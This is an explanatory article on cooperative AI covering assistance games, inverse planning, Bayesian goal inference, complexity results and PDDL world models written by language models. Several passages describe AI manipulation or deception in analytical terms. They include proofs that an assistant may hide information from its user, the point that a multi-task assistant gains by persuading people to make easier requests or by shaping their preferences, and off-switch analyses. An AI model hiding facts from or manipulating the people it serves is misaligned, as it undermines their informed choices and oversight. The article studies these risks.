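# Designing Cooperative AI Agents with Game Theory and Models of the Mind

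## The idea and the concepts it rests on

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies agents that help people, or that work with people and one another to everyone's benefit. An agent here is any program or robot that chooses its own actions. One way to build a cooperative agent is to give it explicit models, which are descriptions of the world it acts in and of how the people and other agents around it make choices. The agent uses these models to work out what the others want, and then plans actions that help.

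A person setting a dinner table carries over three plates and asks a helper, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, so two of each would literally satisfy the request, but a human helper brings three of each because there are three plates. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses this scene to test an artificial assistant in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The assistant has to calculate that it should bring three of each.

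The calculation starts from a world model, an explicit description of the possible states, the actions and what each action changes. In the kitchen, a state records where every plate and fork is, and the action of carrying a fork moves it from the drawer to the table. The assistant also needs a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each human action, given the person's goal and situation. Someone laying a table for three will usually fetch three plates and hardly ever five. In the inference step, the assistant uses the human model to work out what the person probably wants from what they did. It then plans by using the world model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, until it finds one that gets the table laid with little effort.

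### Belief, utility and the other player

Some invented numbers make the steps concrete. Suppose the helper starts with no idea whether the table is for two, three or four people, and gives each possibility a probability of one third. Those probabilities are its belief, the term for the probabilities an agent assigns to things it cannot observe. It then sees three plates go down and hears the request for cutlery. Say the human model puts the chance of seeing exactly this at 0.60 if the table is for three, at 0.10 if it is for four (some people ask before they have finished with the plates) and at 0.05 if it is for two. Bayes' rule combines the old belief with the new evidence:

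P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

The old probabilities are equal here, so they cancel. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the new belief, which is 80 per cent for a table for three, about 13 per cent for four and about 7 per cent for two.

To decide how many forks to fetch, the helper needs a utility as well as a belief. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The helper uses it to compute each option's expected utility, which is the average utility over the possible goals, weighted by the belief. Suppose a second trip to the kitchen lowers utility by 1 and putting away an unneeded fork lowers it by 0.25. Bringing three forks then lowers expected utility by 0.15 and bringing four lowers it by 0.23, so the helper should bring three. If putting away a spare fork lowers utility by only 0.1, the figures become 0.14 and 0.09,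 and the helper should bring four, even though three is still by far the most likely number. This is a large part of why the helper keeps a whole belief and not just a best guess.

In this literature, a rational agent picks the action with the best expected outcome, given its beliefs and goals. The goals need not be sensible or selfish. An agent's policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent may meet. People are not perfectly rational, so the human model usually assumes they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. A parameter, beta, sets how reliably they do so.

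The person asked for the forks because she expected somebody to fetch them. If she had been alone in the house, she would have gone to the drawer herself. Her actions depend on what she thinks the helper will do, so the situation is a game. A Markov game is a game over time in which all players' actions together determine the next state and the rewards. An assistance game is a Markov game in which a human and an assistant share one reward, and only the human knows at the start what it is.

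Games are hard to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a common simplification and fix the human model in advance. The person then counts as part of the environment, and the game becomes a decision problem for one agent. Because the agent cannot observe part of the state, the person's goal, this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the agent must act on its belief about the state. Psychologists use the phrase theory of mind for the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to others. A human model combined with Bayes' rule is a simple mechanical version of this ability.

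### Where the approach came from

One source of these ideas was the problem of getting several robots to coordinate when they haven't been told what the others will do. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee worked on this problem for robots in a nuclear reactor, and in 1995 they gave their Recursive Modeling Method a full mathematical form (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*). An agent using the method writes down its own payoffs for every combination of actions, then its estimate of the other agent's payoffs. If it knows enough, it also writes down what it thinks the other agent believes the first agent's payoffs are, and so on.

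Their example has two robot vehicles scouting a hazardous site. There is a near observation point, with information worth 2, and a higher one, with information worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either of them learns, but each pays for its own travel. For the first robot the trip costs 1 to the near point and 2 to the high one. Its payoffs are these:

| First robot | Second robot at near point | Second robot at high point | Second robot stays put |
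|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to near point | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Goes to high point | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The best outcome, worth 5, requires the second robot to take the high point. But there are trees in the way, and the first robot puts the chance that its partner can see the high point at only 0.1. It predicts that its partner will go there if it sees the point and stay put otherwise. Going to the near point is therefore worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 to the first robot, while going to the high point is worth 2, so it should go to the high point itself.

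Game theorists ordinarily look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is the best response to the others. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee instead asked what one agent should do now, given its limited knowledge. In their scheme, the agent nests models within models until its information runs out. At the deepest level, it treats all of the other agent's actions as equally likely, and it solves the nested models from the bottom up. The scheme also allows for an "agent" that is not rational and may be an inanimate object, such as a piece of furniture.

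The 0.1 in the example comes from the density of the foliage and the first robot's information about its partner's sensors, not from watching the partner move. Psychologists had been asking how people infer a goal from movements, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, answered with the same theory of rational choice. They started from the principle of rationality, the expectation that others will act roughly efficiently to get what they want, given what they believe. Infants between six and twelve months old seem to hold some version of it, since they expect even a moving shape on a screen to take an efficient path to its goal. An observer with this expectation can use inverse planning, which means working out which goals would have led a planner to act as the observed person did. Baker and colleagues compare this to vision, where many scenes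 could have produced the same image. Many goals can likewise produce the same few steps, so the observer needs prior expectations about which goals are plausible.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. In three experiments, the viewers judged a figure's goal while it moved, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what the figure would do next. The study compared models that defined goals differently. One, for instance, allowed the goal to change along the way, and another allowed subgoals. The comparison also included a simpler rule based on low-level motion cues. Baker and colleagues took the results as quantitative evidence that people infer goals in an approximately rational way. The setting was very simple, however, because the figure could see the entire maze and its beliefs never differed from the facts. The viewers also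 only watched and did not have to help the figure.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees the state of the world and every action of the user, but not the user's goal, which stays the same throughout an episode. The assistant and user take turns, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing. This is a special case of a POMDP. The assistant starts by assuming that the user is "close to rational", which quickly gives it a model of the user, and corrects that assumption as it watches. Fern and colleagues tested the model with people in two game-like environments, and in a desktop program where the assistant guessed which folder the user wanted and offered a shortcut. The assistant substantially reduced users' work in all three, with modest computation.

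In that model, the user is part of the environment and acts the same way whether or not she thinks the assistant is learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues changed this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) by making the human a player. In their example, making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it the task. A person who wants the robot to learn will show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what a certain button does. They proved that a human who acts as if the robot were not there is, in general, not playing the best joint policy. Researchers now call these games assistance games. Exact solutions are still too slow to compute while a robot is running, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

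### The programmes that joined the lines

The computation in the maze experiments is nearly identical to the one a robot uses to learn a human's reward, and Baker and colleagues themselves gave the roboticists' term, "inverse reinforcement learning", as another name for what they were doing. A single account that also covered partners with their own interests came later. Max Kleiman-Weiner attempted one in a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), supervised by Joshua Tenenbaum and with Rebecca Saxe on the committee. The thesis combined Bayesian models of how an individual learns with game-theoretic models of how several agents cooperate. Its aims were to explain people and to find out how to build machines that can "understand, learn from, and cooperate with people".

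In one of the thesis's games, two players on a grid each score by reaching a square of their own colour. Both can score if they go round by the sides. If both take the shorter route through the middle, they collide and only one scores. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* describes a model in which an agent plans cooperation by treating the pair as a single agent that controls both bodies. It plans competition by working out a best response, the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. The two plans also serve as the human model. The agent infers whether it faces a friend or a rival by checking which plan better explains the other player's last move, and it responds in kind. People in the experiments could make the same inference from a single ambiguous step.

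Tan Zhi-Xuan's 2025 MIT thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, takes up the engineering side. It covers fast inference of goals from actions, the assistant that fetches the forks, and agents that learn social norms by watching a community. A norm is a rule that members of a group mostly follow and expect one another to follow. All three projects use probabilistic programs, which define a probability model through random choices and which an engineer can run backwards to infer causes. The defence announcement (MIT CSAIL's *Thesis Defense*) lists on the committee both Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the inverse-planning paper, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the paper on the first assistance game. The fork-fetching assistant draws on both lines of work. Its human model is fixed, as in Fern and colleagues' work, but the person in that model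 makes a plan for two and expects the assistant to carry out its part.

Zhi-Xuan now runs the Cooperative Systems and Intelligence (CoSI) lab at the National University of Singapore. The lab's aim, according to the university's profile (NUS Computing's *TAN Zhi Xuan*), is "scaling cooperative intelligence via rational, model-based AI engineering". For a graduate seminar, CoSI Lab (2025) described an approach that treats both humans and AI systems as approximately rational agents with probabilistic models of the social world. The approach covers assistance and teamwork as well as norms, institutions and negotiation. By 2026 it was called "rational cooperative AI", and Zhi-Xuan presented it at a summer school as a way to build agents that are cooperative by design (Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026)).

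### The case its proponents make

The programme's boldest claim, made in *Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024), is that agents with explicit models learned complex social norms from six to seven orders of magnitude less experience than model-free agents, which learn what to do from reward alone. The agents with explicit models already assume that the community follows shared rules, so they only have to find out which ones.

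A second claim is that these agents' uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the things they hold to be 80 per cent likely turn out true about 80 per cent of the time. Zhi-Xuan points out that if the person at the dinner table asks for forks before putting out any plates, the assistant's belief stays spread over several goals, which signals that it should ask a question. The assistant of 2024 could not yet do so, and its designers listed clarifying questions as future work.

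Engineers can also inspect explicit models. When the helper brings four forks to a table for three, an engineer can check the belief it held and the costs it used to find which was wrong. Zhi-Xuan's personal page lists "more auditable AI systems with stronger algorithmic guarantees" as a goal.

In the grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Zhi-Xuan acknowledges that approaches of this kind were often too slow for real-time use in complex environments and lacked convenient software, but argues that faster inference and better tools have largely solved these problems. Zhi-Xuan also criticises assistants built on the language models available at the time for unreliable planning and weak theory of mind.

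A model-free learner would instead learn to lay the table by trial and error over many dinners, receiving a reward when the table was set correctly. It would end up with a policy but no separate representation of what the person wanted. An imitator would copy recordings of good helpers, which works as long as the new dinner resembles the recorded ones. A designer could also describe the scene to a language model, or show it a picture, and ask what to fetch; the model would draw on what it had learned in training about tables and requests. Real systems mix these methods. The fork-fetching assistant uses a language model only to estimate how likely a person with a given plan would be to say the words the assistant has just heard. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's plan and a planner to choose its own actions.

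## Stating the cooperation problem as a game

The designer of a cooperative agent must decide, before building it, who shares which goals and who knows what. These decisions determine the kind of game the agent plays. The agent cannot revise them later, because it draws all its inferences within that game.

| Kind of game | Rewards | Knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | One, shared | Both players see the world, but only the human knows the reward | A helper fetches a drink without knowing which one the person wants |
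| Team with private observations | One, shared | Each player sees only part of the world | Two robots search different floors of a building |
| Mixed-motive game | Each player has its own | Varies | Two flatmates divide the housework |

An assistance game suits a designer who also decides what the agent wants. Economists study a related problem, in which an employer uses pay and bonuses to get an employee to work towards the employer's profit despite her own competing desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot has no desires of its own to overcome. If its makers could write down the right reward, they could program it in, so the only obstacle is missing information.

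Choosing the wrong game causes harm even when every later step is correct. Suppose an agent negotiates the housework for one flatmate, and the other flatmate says she can't stand washing up. If the designer set this up as an assistance game, the agent treats her statement as honest evidence about a shared reward and agrees that its own client will do the dishes. In a mixed-motive game, the agent would also consider that she has a reason to say this whether or not it is true.

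The opposite mistake is to treat the agent's own user as a rival, which may lead the agent to withhold facts that would have helped her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when interests compete, making a fact known to everyone can leave every player worse off. But when the players share one reward, extra information never lowers what the best pair of policies can achieve.

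Designers can also make wrong assumptions about what each player knows. In an assistance game, both players see the whole world. Suppose a person opens a cupboard to look for cups, and the assistant knows that the cups are in the dishwasher. The assistant assumes that she knows this too, so it can't attribute her choice to a mistaken belief. It concludes that she wants something that is in the cupboard, such as a plate, and hands her one.

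### When each player sees only part of the world

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a game that allows for such mistakes. In addition to the states, actions and shared reward, it has a set of observations for each player, and each player must choose its actions using only its own observations. With only one player, it is an ordinary POMDP.

A second player makes the problem much harder. A single agent can compress everything it has seen into a belief about the state. In a Dec-POMDP, the best action also depends on what the other player has seen and will therefore do, and *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that no such compact summary is available in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such players over a limited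 number of steps is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

Emmons and colleagues study this harder kind of assistance game, in which both players may have private observations. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever hide something from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effects and given her more information.

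They proved that the best assistant must sometimes interfere. Interfering may be its only way to pass on what it knows. For example, an assistant that cannot speak could turn a tin's label to the wall to tell the person that the tin is empty. It may also hide something to learn her preferences from what she then chooses. And if she makes more errors when she has more to consider, as a Boltzmann-rational person can, it may hide details to make her decision easier. Once the person has a channel for stating her preferences, the assistant no longer needs to hide things to learn them, which is a good reason to build such a channel.

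### The assistance game in symbols

Researchers still use essentially the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave in 2016. An assistance game consists of:

- S, the set of world states
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ
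- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and parameter
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution P₀ that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout the game. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. θ can stand for anything that defines the task. For a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero*.

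The human's policy πᴴ chooses actions from the state and θ. The robot's policy πᴿ cannot use θ, so it relies on the history of states and actions. The joint return of the two policies is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where t counts the steps from zero and E is the average over everything that chance and the players may do. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest J. The formula contains no bonus for teaching or for learning. If the human teaches and the robot learns, it is because this raises the reward they share.

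If the designer fixes πᴴ in advance, as with the fork-fetching assistant, the game becomes a POMDP for the robot. Its state is the pair (s, θ), and the human policy and the world model together give the probability of what happens next:

P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

After each human action, the robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, with πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) as the likelihood. The policy with the highest J is then the best response to πᴴ, but it may serve the real person badly if πᴴ is a poor model of them.

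Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduced the full game, in which the human's policy is not fixed, to a POMDP. They imagined a coordinator who sees everything both players see except θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that says which action to take for each possible θ. The human's private information is a single fact that never changes, so the problem is exponentially easier than a general Dec-POMDP. The best policies need only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. A real kitchen has no such coordinator, so the solution shows what the pair could achieve if they agreed on everything beforehand, but not how a person and a robot would arrive at the same plan.

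### Why human actions double as signals

Take a person who wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. Fetching the right drink is worth 10 and fetching the wrong one is worth −5. If the robot acts at once, tea is the better bet:

Tea: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

Coffee: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1

Suppose the person can first take out either the teapot or the coffee pot, which takes 1 unit of effort. The robot then knows what she wants, and the pair gets 10 − 1 = 9. That is 5 more than if she let the robot guess, even if taking out the pot saves the robot no work, because her action changes what the robot believes. She should do it whenever it takes less than 6 units of effort.

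A person who plans for both herself and the robot can do better still. She takes out the coffee pot if she wants coffee and does nothing if she wants tea. The robot treats her waiting as a request for tea, and the pair averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. But the pair can do badly if they have different codes in mind. Suppose she takes out the teapot if she wants tea and waits if she wants coffee, while the robot thinks that waiting means nothing. The robot still fetches tea whenever she waits, so the pair averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−5) = 3.4, which is worse than if she had never tried to signal.

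A person's ordinary work also gives a robot information about what she wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so if she ignores the robot she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects people to work this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each and the robot responds by making 50 of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint policy, everyone with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55 makes one of each.

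A robot that assumes people ignore it can even leave them with no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability b, and she puts her block at the side. The robot expects someone building the other shape to start there half the time, so its belief in the first shape can rise only to 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. If b is 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. She can't fix this by starting on top, because her shape needs both new blocks at the side.

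A robot that expects her to signal would get this right. Somebody who wanted the mixed shape could have signalled it unambiguously by putting the block on top, without losing any reward, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. A proof in the same paper shows that one round of such reasoning gives the best joint policy whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The computation is fast because its time grows in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. But the proof assumes a fully rational person who reasons about the robot in this way, and the block example is a calculation with no human participants.

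### How much computing it takes

Early solvers were impractical for all but tiny games because the coordinator had too many rules to consider. With three human actions and six possible rewards, the coordinator has 3⁶ = 729 rules to consider at each step, and each additional possible reward triples that number.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ and sees everything else, so the planner can calculate her best action for each θ without trying out all the rules. It then searches only over the robot's actions, and the result is still optimal. The method also works when the human is only Boltzmann-rational.

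One test compared the older and newer methods on a cooking game in which only the person knows the recipe, and the person and the robot can each add one ingredient per turn. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the newer one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. The older method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the newer one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

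The solutions contained signals that nobody had programmed. In a game with two recipes, the person added tomatoes if she wanted soup, because the sandwich had none. If she wanted the sandwich, she did nothing for a turn, since adding any ingredient was more likely to confuse the robot. The pair made the right recipe every time. When the simulated person acted as if she were alone, and the robot assumed she would, they failed up to half the time. But nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated people, and Malik and colleagues describe their one pilot study with real people as very preliminary. By 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues had trained an assistant as a best response to a fixed model of a human, in a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

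None of this guaranteed that a human and an assistant who learn separately would end up with a good pair of policies in a reasonable time. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first such guarantee in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, for a game that repeats over T rounds. In each round the person sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant finds out how large the reward was, but not what another response would have earned. The measure of success is assistance regret:

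regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight) − (total reward that the players earned)

When α = 1, the average reward is compared with what the best fixed pair would have earned. The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so over enough rounds the average reward is at least about 63 per cent of that amount.

The 63 per cent comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response to each human action. In each round, the person picks the entry that best suits her θ. Adding an entry helps a short menu more than a long one, which probably has something suitable already. Mathematicians call functions with such diminishing returns submodular, and fast methods can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the maximum.

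Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can improve on this factor. They started from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose the k sets from a collection that together contain the most elements. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a possible θ, each set is an action the assistant can take, and the person has k actions that serve only as signals. The players score 1 if the assistant picks a set that contains θ. The assistant can attach one set to each signal, so finding the best policy means finding the best k sets. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the best coverage is NP-hard, so guaranteeing more than that fraction of the best score in an assistance game is NP-hard too. For learning over repeated rounds, the limit holds unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could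 solve every problem in NP.

The players need less time if they start with a common code. Without one, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4) and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they agree beforehand on a code in which the human uses a string of actions to tell the assistant which policy to switch to, regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving regret per round takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can beat T^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

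The assumptions are unrealistic for a household. In each round, the person has to calculate what a planner controlling both players would do, then play her half of the plan while the assistant adapts to her. Two programs could do this, as could an assistant training with a simulated user, but a person who wants a cup of tea is unlikely to. Each round also consists of only one action and one response.

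The preferences may differ from round to round, but they must be fixed before play begins. If they can react to what the players do, the players may never match the best fixed policies. With three possible preferences and two signals, for example, an adversary who chooses each preference after studying past play can limit the players to being right half the time on average, when the best fixed policies would have been right at least two thirds of the time. Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, but their preferences do change in response to what it does.

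### Does a person have one reward function?

If what a person wants depends partly on how her assistant behaves, there may be no fixed θ for the assistant to discover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue broadly against treating preferences as the target. This criticism comes from inside the field, since the paper's first author also led the work on the fork-fetching assistant.

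Their first argument is that a reward function puts every outcome on a single scale, and people often can't do this. They describe somebody who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option to the other. The two aren't equally good to her either, because if they were, a small extra payment on one side would make her prefer it. Yet R has to give one option a higher number or give them the same number, and either would be wrong.

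They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, when they have to choose. An assistant that knows only which options a person preferred has little evidence about what she would prefer when she meets a new kind of option. Some preferences depend on other people. For example, a parent's preferences depend on their child's welfare.

A person's preferences also change. When they change only because she is learning, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she knew more. But her preferences may also drift, or change because she deliberately takes up a new way of life or gets used to bad circumstances. In those cases, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. An assistant that serves whatever she wants now may also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfied preferences are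 a poor test of such an assistant, because it could satisfy them either while respecting her agency or by shaping what she wants.

Defenders of assistance games can answer much of this. The parameter θ need not cover a person's whole life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another, and a reward function can represent the result. Designers can also include more information in the state. A single fixed θ can describe a person who likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon if the state includes the time of day, and a promise can affect the reward if the state records that she made it.

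*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) change the game itself. Both argue that an earlier analysis of whether a robot would let a person switch it off left out how the robot learns her preferences. In their version, the person's messages are her preferences about an underlying decision, and she may be unable to compare some of the options.

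*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. This objection is harder to answer. Bayes' rule can only divide the robot's belief among the members of Θ. If the would-be emigrant has no ranking, no member of Θ describes her, but the robot's probabilities still add up to one. With enough observations, it may become confident of a ranking she never made. Adding incomplete rankings to Θ does not fully solve this, because J needs a number for every outcome. The designer would also need a rule for what the robot should do when the person cannot compare her options.

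Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer such a rule. When a person faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision and takes no view on which option is best. The researchers would align general-purpose assistants with standards for that role, negotiated among the people affected, and let each assistant learn its user's preferences within those standards. Their account still begins with the idea that an assistant should not presume to know what the person wants, for which they cite the 2016 paper on assistance games.

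The two sides therefore disagree little about a robot that fetches drinks, but much more about an assistant that stays with someone for years. A designer can use the assistance game unchanged for a single task. Using it for a series of tasks is riskier, even if each has its own reward, because an assistant that adds up its rewards across tasks gains by persuading the person to make requests that are easier to satisfy. Its return should therefore count only the rewards from the current task.

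## Writing the model of the world

Engineers write a world model as a set of objects, relations and actions, because even a small kitchen has too many states to list one by one. The planner computes the states it needs from this description. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998.

### A kitchen in PDDL

A PDDL model consists of two files. The domain file describes a kind of world: its types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. This one covers a kitchen where agents can pick things up and hand them over:

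```
(define (domain kitchen)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :action-costs)
  (:types agent item place)
  (:predicates
    (at ?a - agent ?p - place)
    (in ?i - item ?p - place)
    (holding ?a - agent ?i - item)
    (hand-free ?a - agent))
  (:functions
    (total-cost) - number
    (effort ?a - agent) - number)

  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?a - agent ?i - item ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?a ?p) (in ?i ?p) (hand-free ?a))
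    :effect (and (holding ?a ?i)
                 (not (in ?i ?p))
                 (not (hand-free ?a))
                 (increase (total-cost) (effort ?a))))

  (:action hand-over
    :parameters (?giver ?taker - agent ?i - item ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?giver ?p) (at ?taker ?p)
                       (holding ?giver ?i) (hand-free ?taker))
    :effect (and (holding ?taker ?i)
                 (not (holding ?giver ?i))
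                 (hand-free ?giver)
                 (not (hand-free ?taker))
                 (increase (total-cost) (effort ?giver)))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, so the single entry for `pick-up` covers every agent, item and place. The predicates are the relations, such as whether an agent is holding an item. An action's precondition lists the facts that must be true before an agent can take that action. To pick up a fork, the helper must be where the fork is and have a free hand. The effect lists the facts that become true and, after `not`, the facts that become false, while all other facts stay the same. The last line of each effect adds the acting agent's effort to the total cost.

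The problem file describes one particular situation:

```
(define (problem bring-a-fork)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects helper person - agent  fork - item  room - place)
  (:init (at helper room) (at person room) (in fork room)
         (hand-free helper) (hand-free person)
         (= (total-cost) 0)
         (= (effort helper) 1) (= (effort person) 3))
  (:goal (holding person fork))
  (:metric minimize (total-cost)))
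```

The planner treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. It looks for the sequence of actions that makes the goal true at the lowest total cost. Here the helper picks up the fork and hands it over, at a total cost of 2. The person could pick it up herself in one step, but that would cost 3. If her action cost only 1, the plan would have her get her own fork while the helper did nothing.

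The notation is compact enough that the domain file would not grow if the world had two agents, ten items and five places. That world would have 82 possible facts, and so about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations of true and false, though most of these are physically impossible.

### Adding chance with a probabilistic program

These files contain one goal and no probabilities. A probabilistic program can add the assistant's belief about the goal and a model of the person. In the kitchen example, the program would draw a goal at random from a list of possible goals, call a planner to find a way to reach it, and then draw the person's actions, which mostly follow the plan but sometimes stray from it. The developer can run the program backwards by fixing the actions to what the person did and inferring which goals were likely to have produced them.

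An exact answer takes too long to compute for all but the smallest programs. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, by Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), explains that modern systems offer "programmable" inference. The developer chooses how to search for likely explanations, for example by random sampling or optimisation, and the system does the mathematics. Gen, the system on which the fork-fetching assistant is built, works this way.

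Gen still needs a program that can read the PDDL files and carry out their actions. Zhi-Xuan wrote PDDL.jl, a library for the programming language Julia, to do this. According to JuliaPlanners' *Architecture Overview*, it includes an interpreter, a compiler and an abstract interpreter, which share one interface. The compiler makes the same model run faster, and the abstract interpreter gives approximate results that can guide a search. The planners are in separate libraries, so a developer can swap one for another or call one from inside a model of a person. In the talk *PDDL.jl*, Tan Zhi-Xuan described the aim as doing for planning what PyTorch does for deep learning. PDDL.jl remains a small project. In April 2026 the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms listed 23 releases but no change to the code for over a year.

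### Who writes the files

The main objection to this method is that somebody has to write the model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* that the work is costly and usually takes an expert. The model also covers only what the expert thought of. For example, the kitchen file above has no dishwasher. If the person loads a cup into one, no action in the file matches what she did, so the assistant can't use her action to work out her goal.

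The usual reply is that language models can now write the files. Researchers call a language model used this way a formaliser. It translates a description into PDDL, and an ordinary planner then searches for a plan.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write both the PDDL domain and problem files from a plain description of a world and a problem, with little more than the names of the actions. The model could edit the files, run a syntax checker and call a planner. It could also send the resulting plan to a second language model, which compared the plan with the description without seeing the PDDL. After at most 50 steps, the system ran the final plan in a simulator that had not been used during the writing.

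With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the best of the six language models Laule and colleagues tried, the plan worked for 95 of 106 problems (89.6 per cent). Two earlier formalisers, which they adapted, reached 45.3 and 34.9 per cent with the same language model. Three of the four test worlds are well-known planning puzzles that may have been in the model's training data. But Laule and colleagues invented the fourth, in which a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, and the system solved 93 per cent of its problems. The results depended heavily on the language model, and with Llama 4 Scout the system solved none of the 106 problems.

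Most of the benefit of feedback came from the second language model, the plan reader. The system solved 68 problems without feedback, 73 with the syntax checker and the planner, and 95 with the plan reader as well. Each version ran only once, so the difference between 68 and 73 may be chance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also found that a planner's error messages added little. Training a much smaller model on examples raised the share of its readable files that a planner could solve from 9.7 to 80.1 per cent. Repairs guided by the planner then raised it only to 80.7 per cent.

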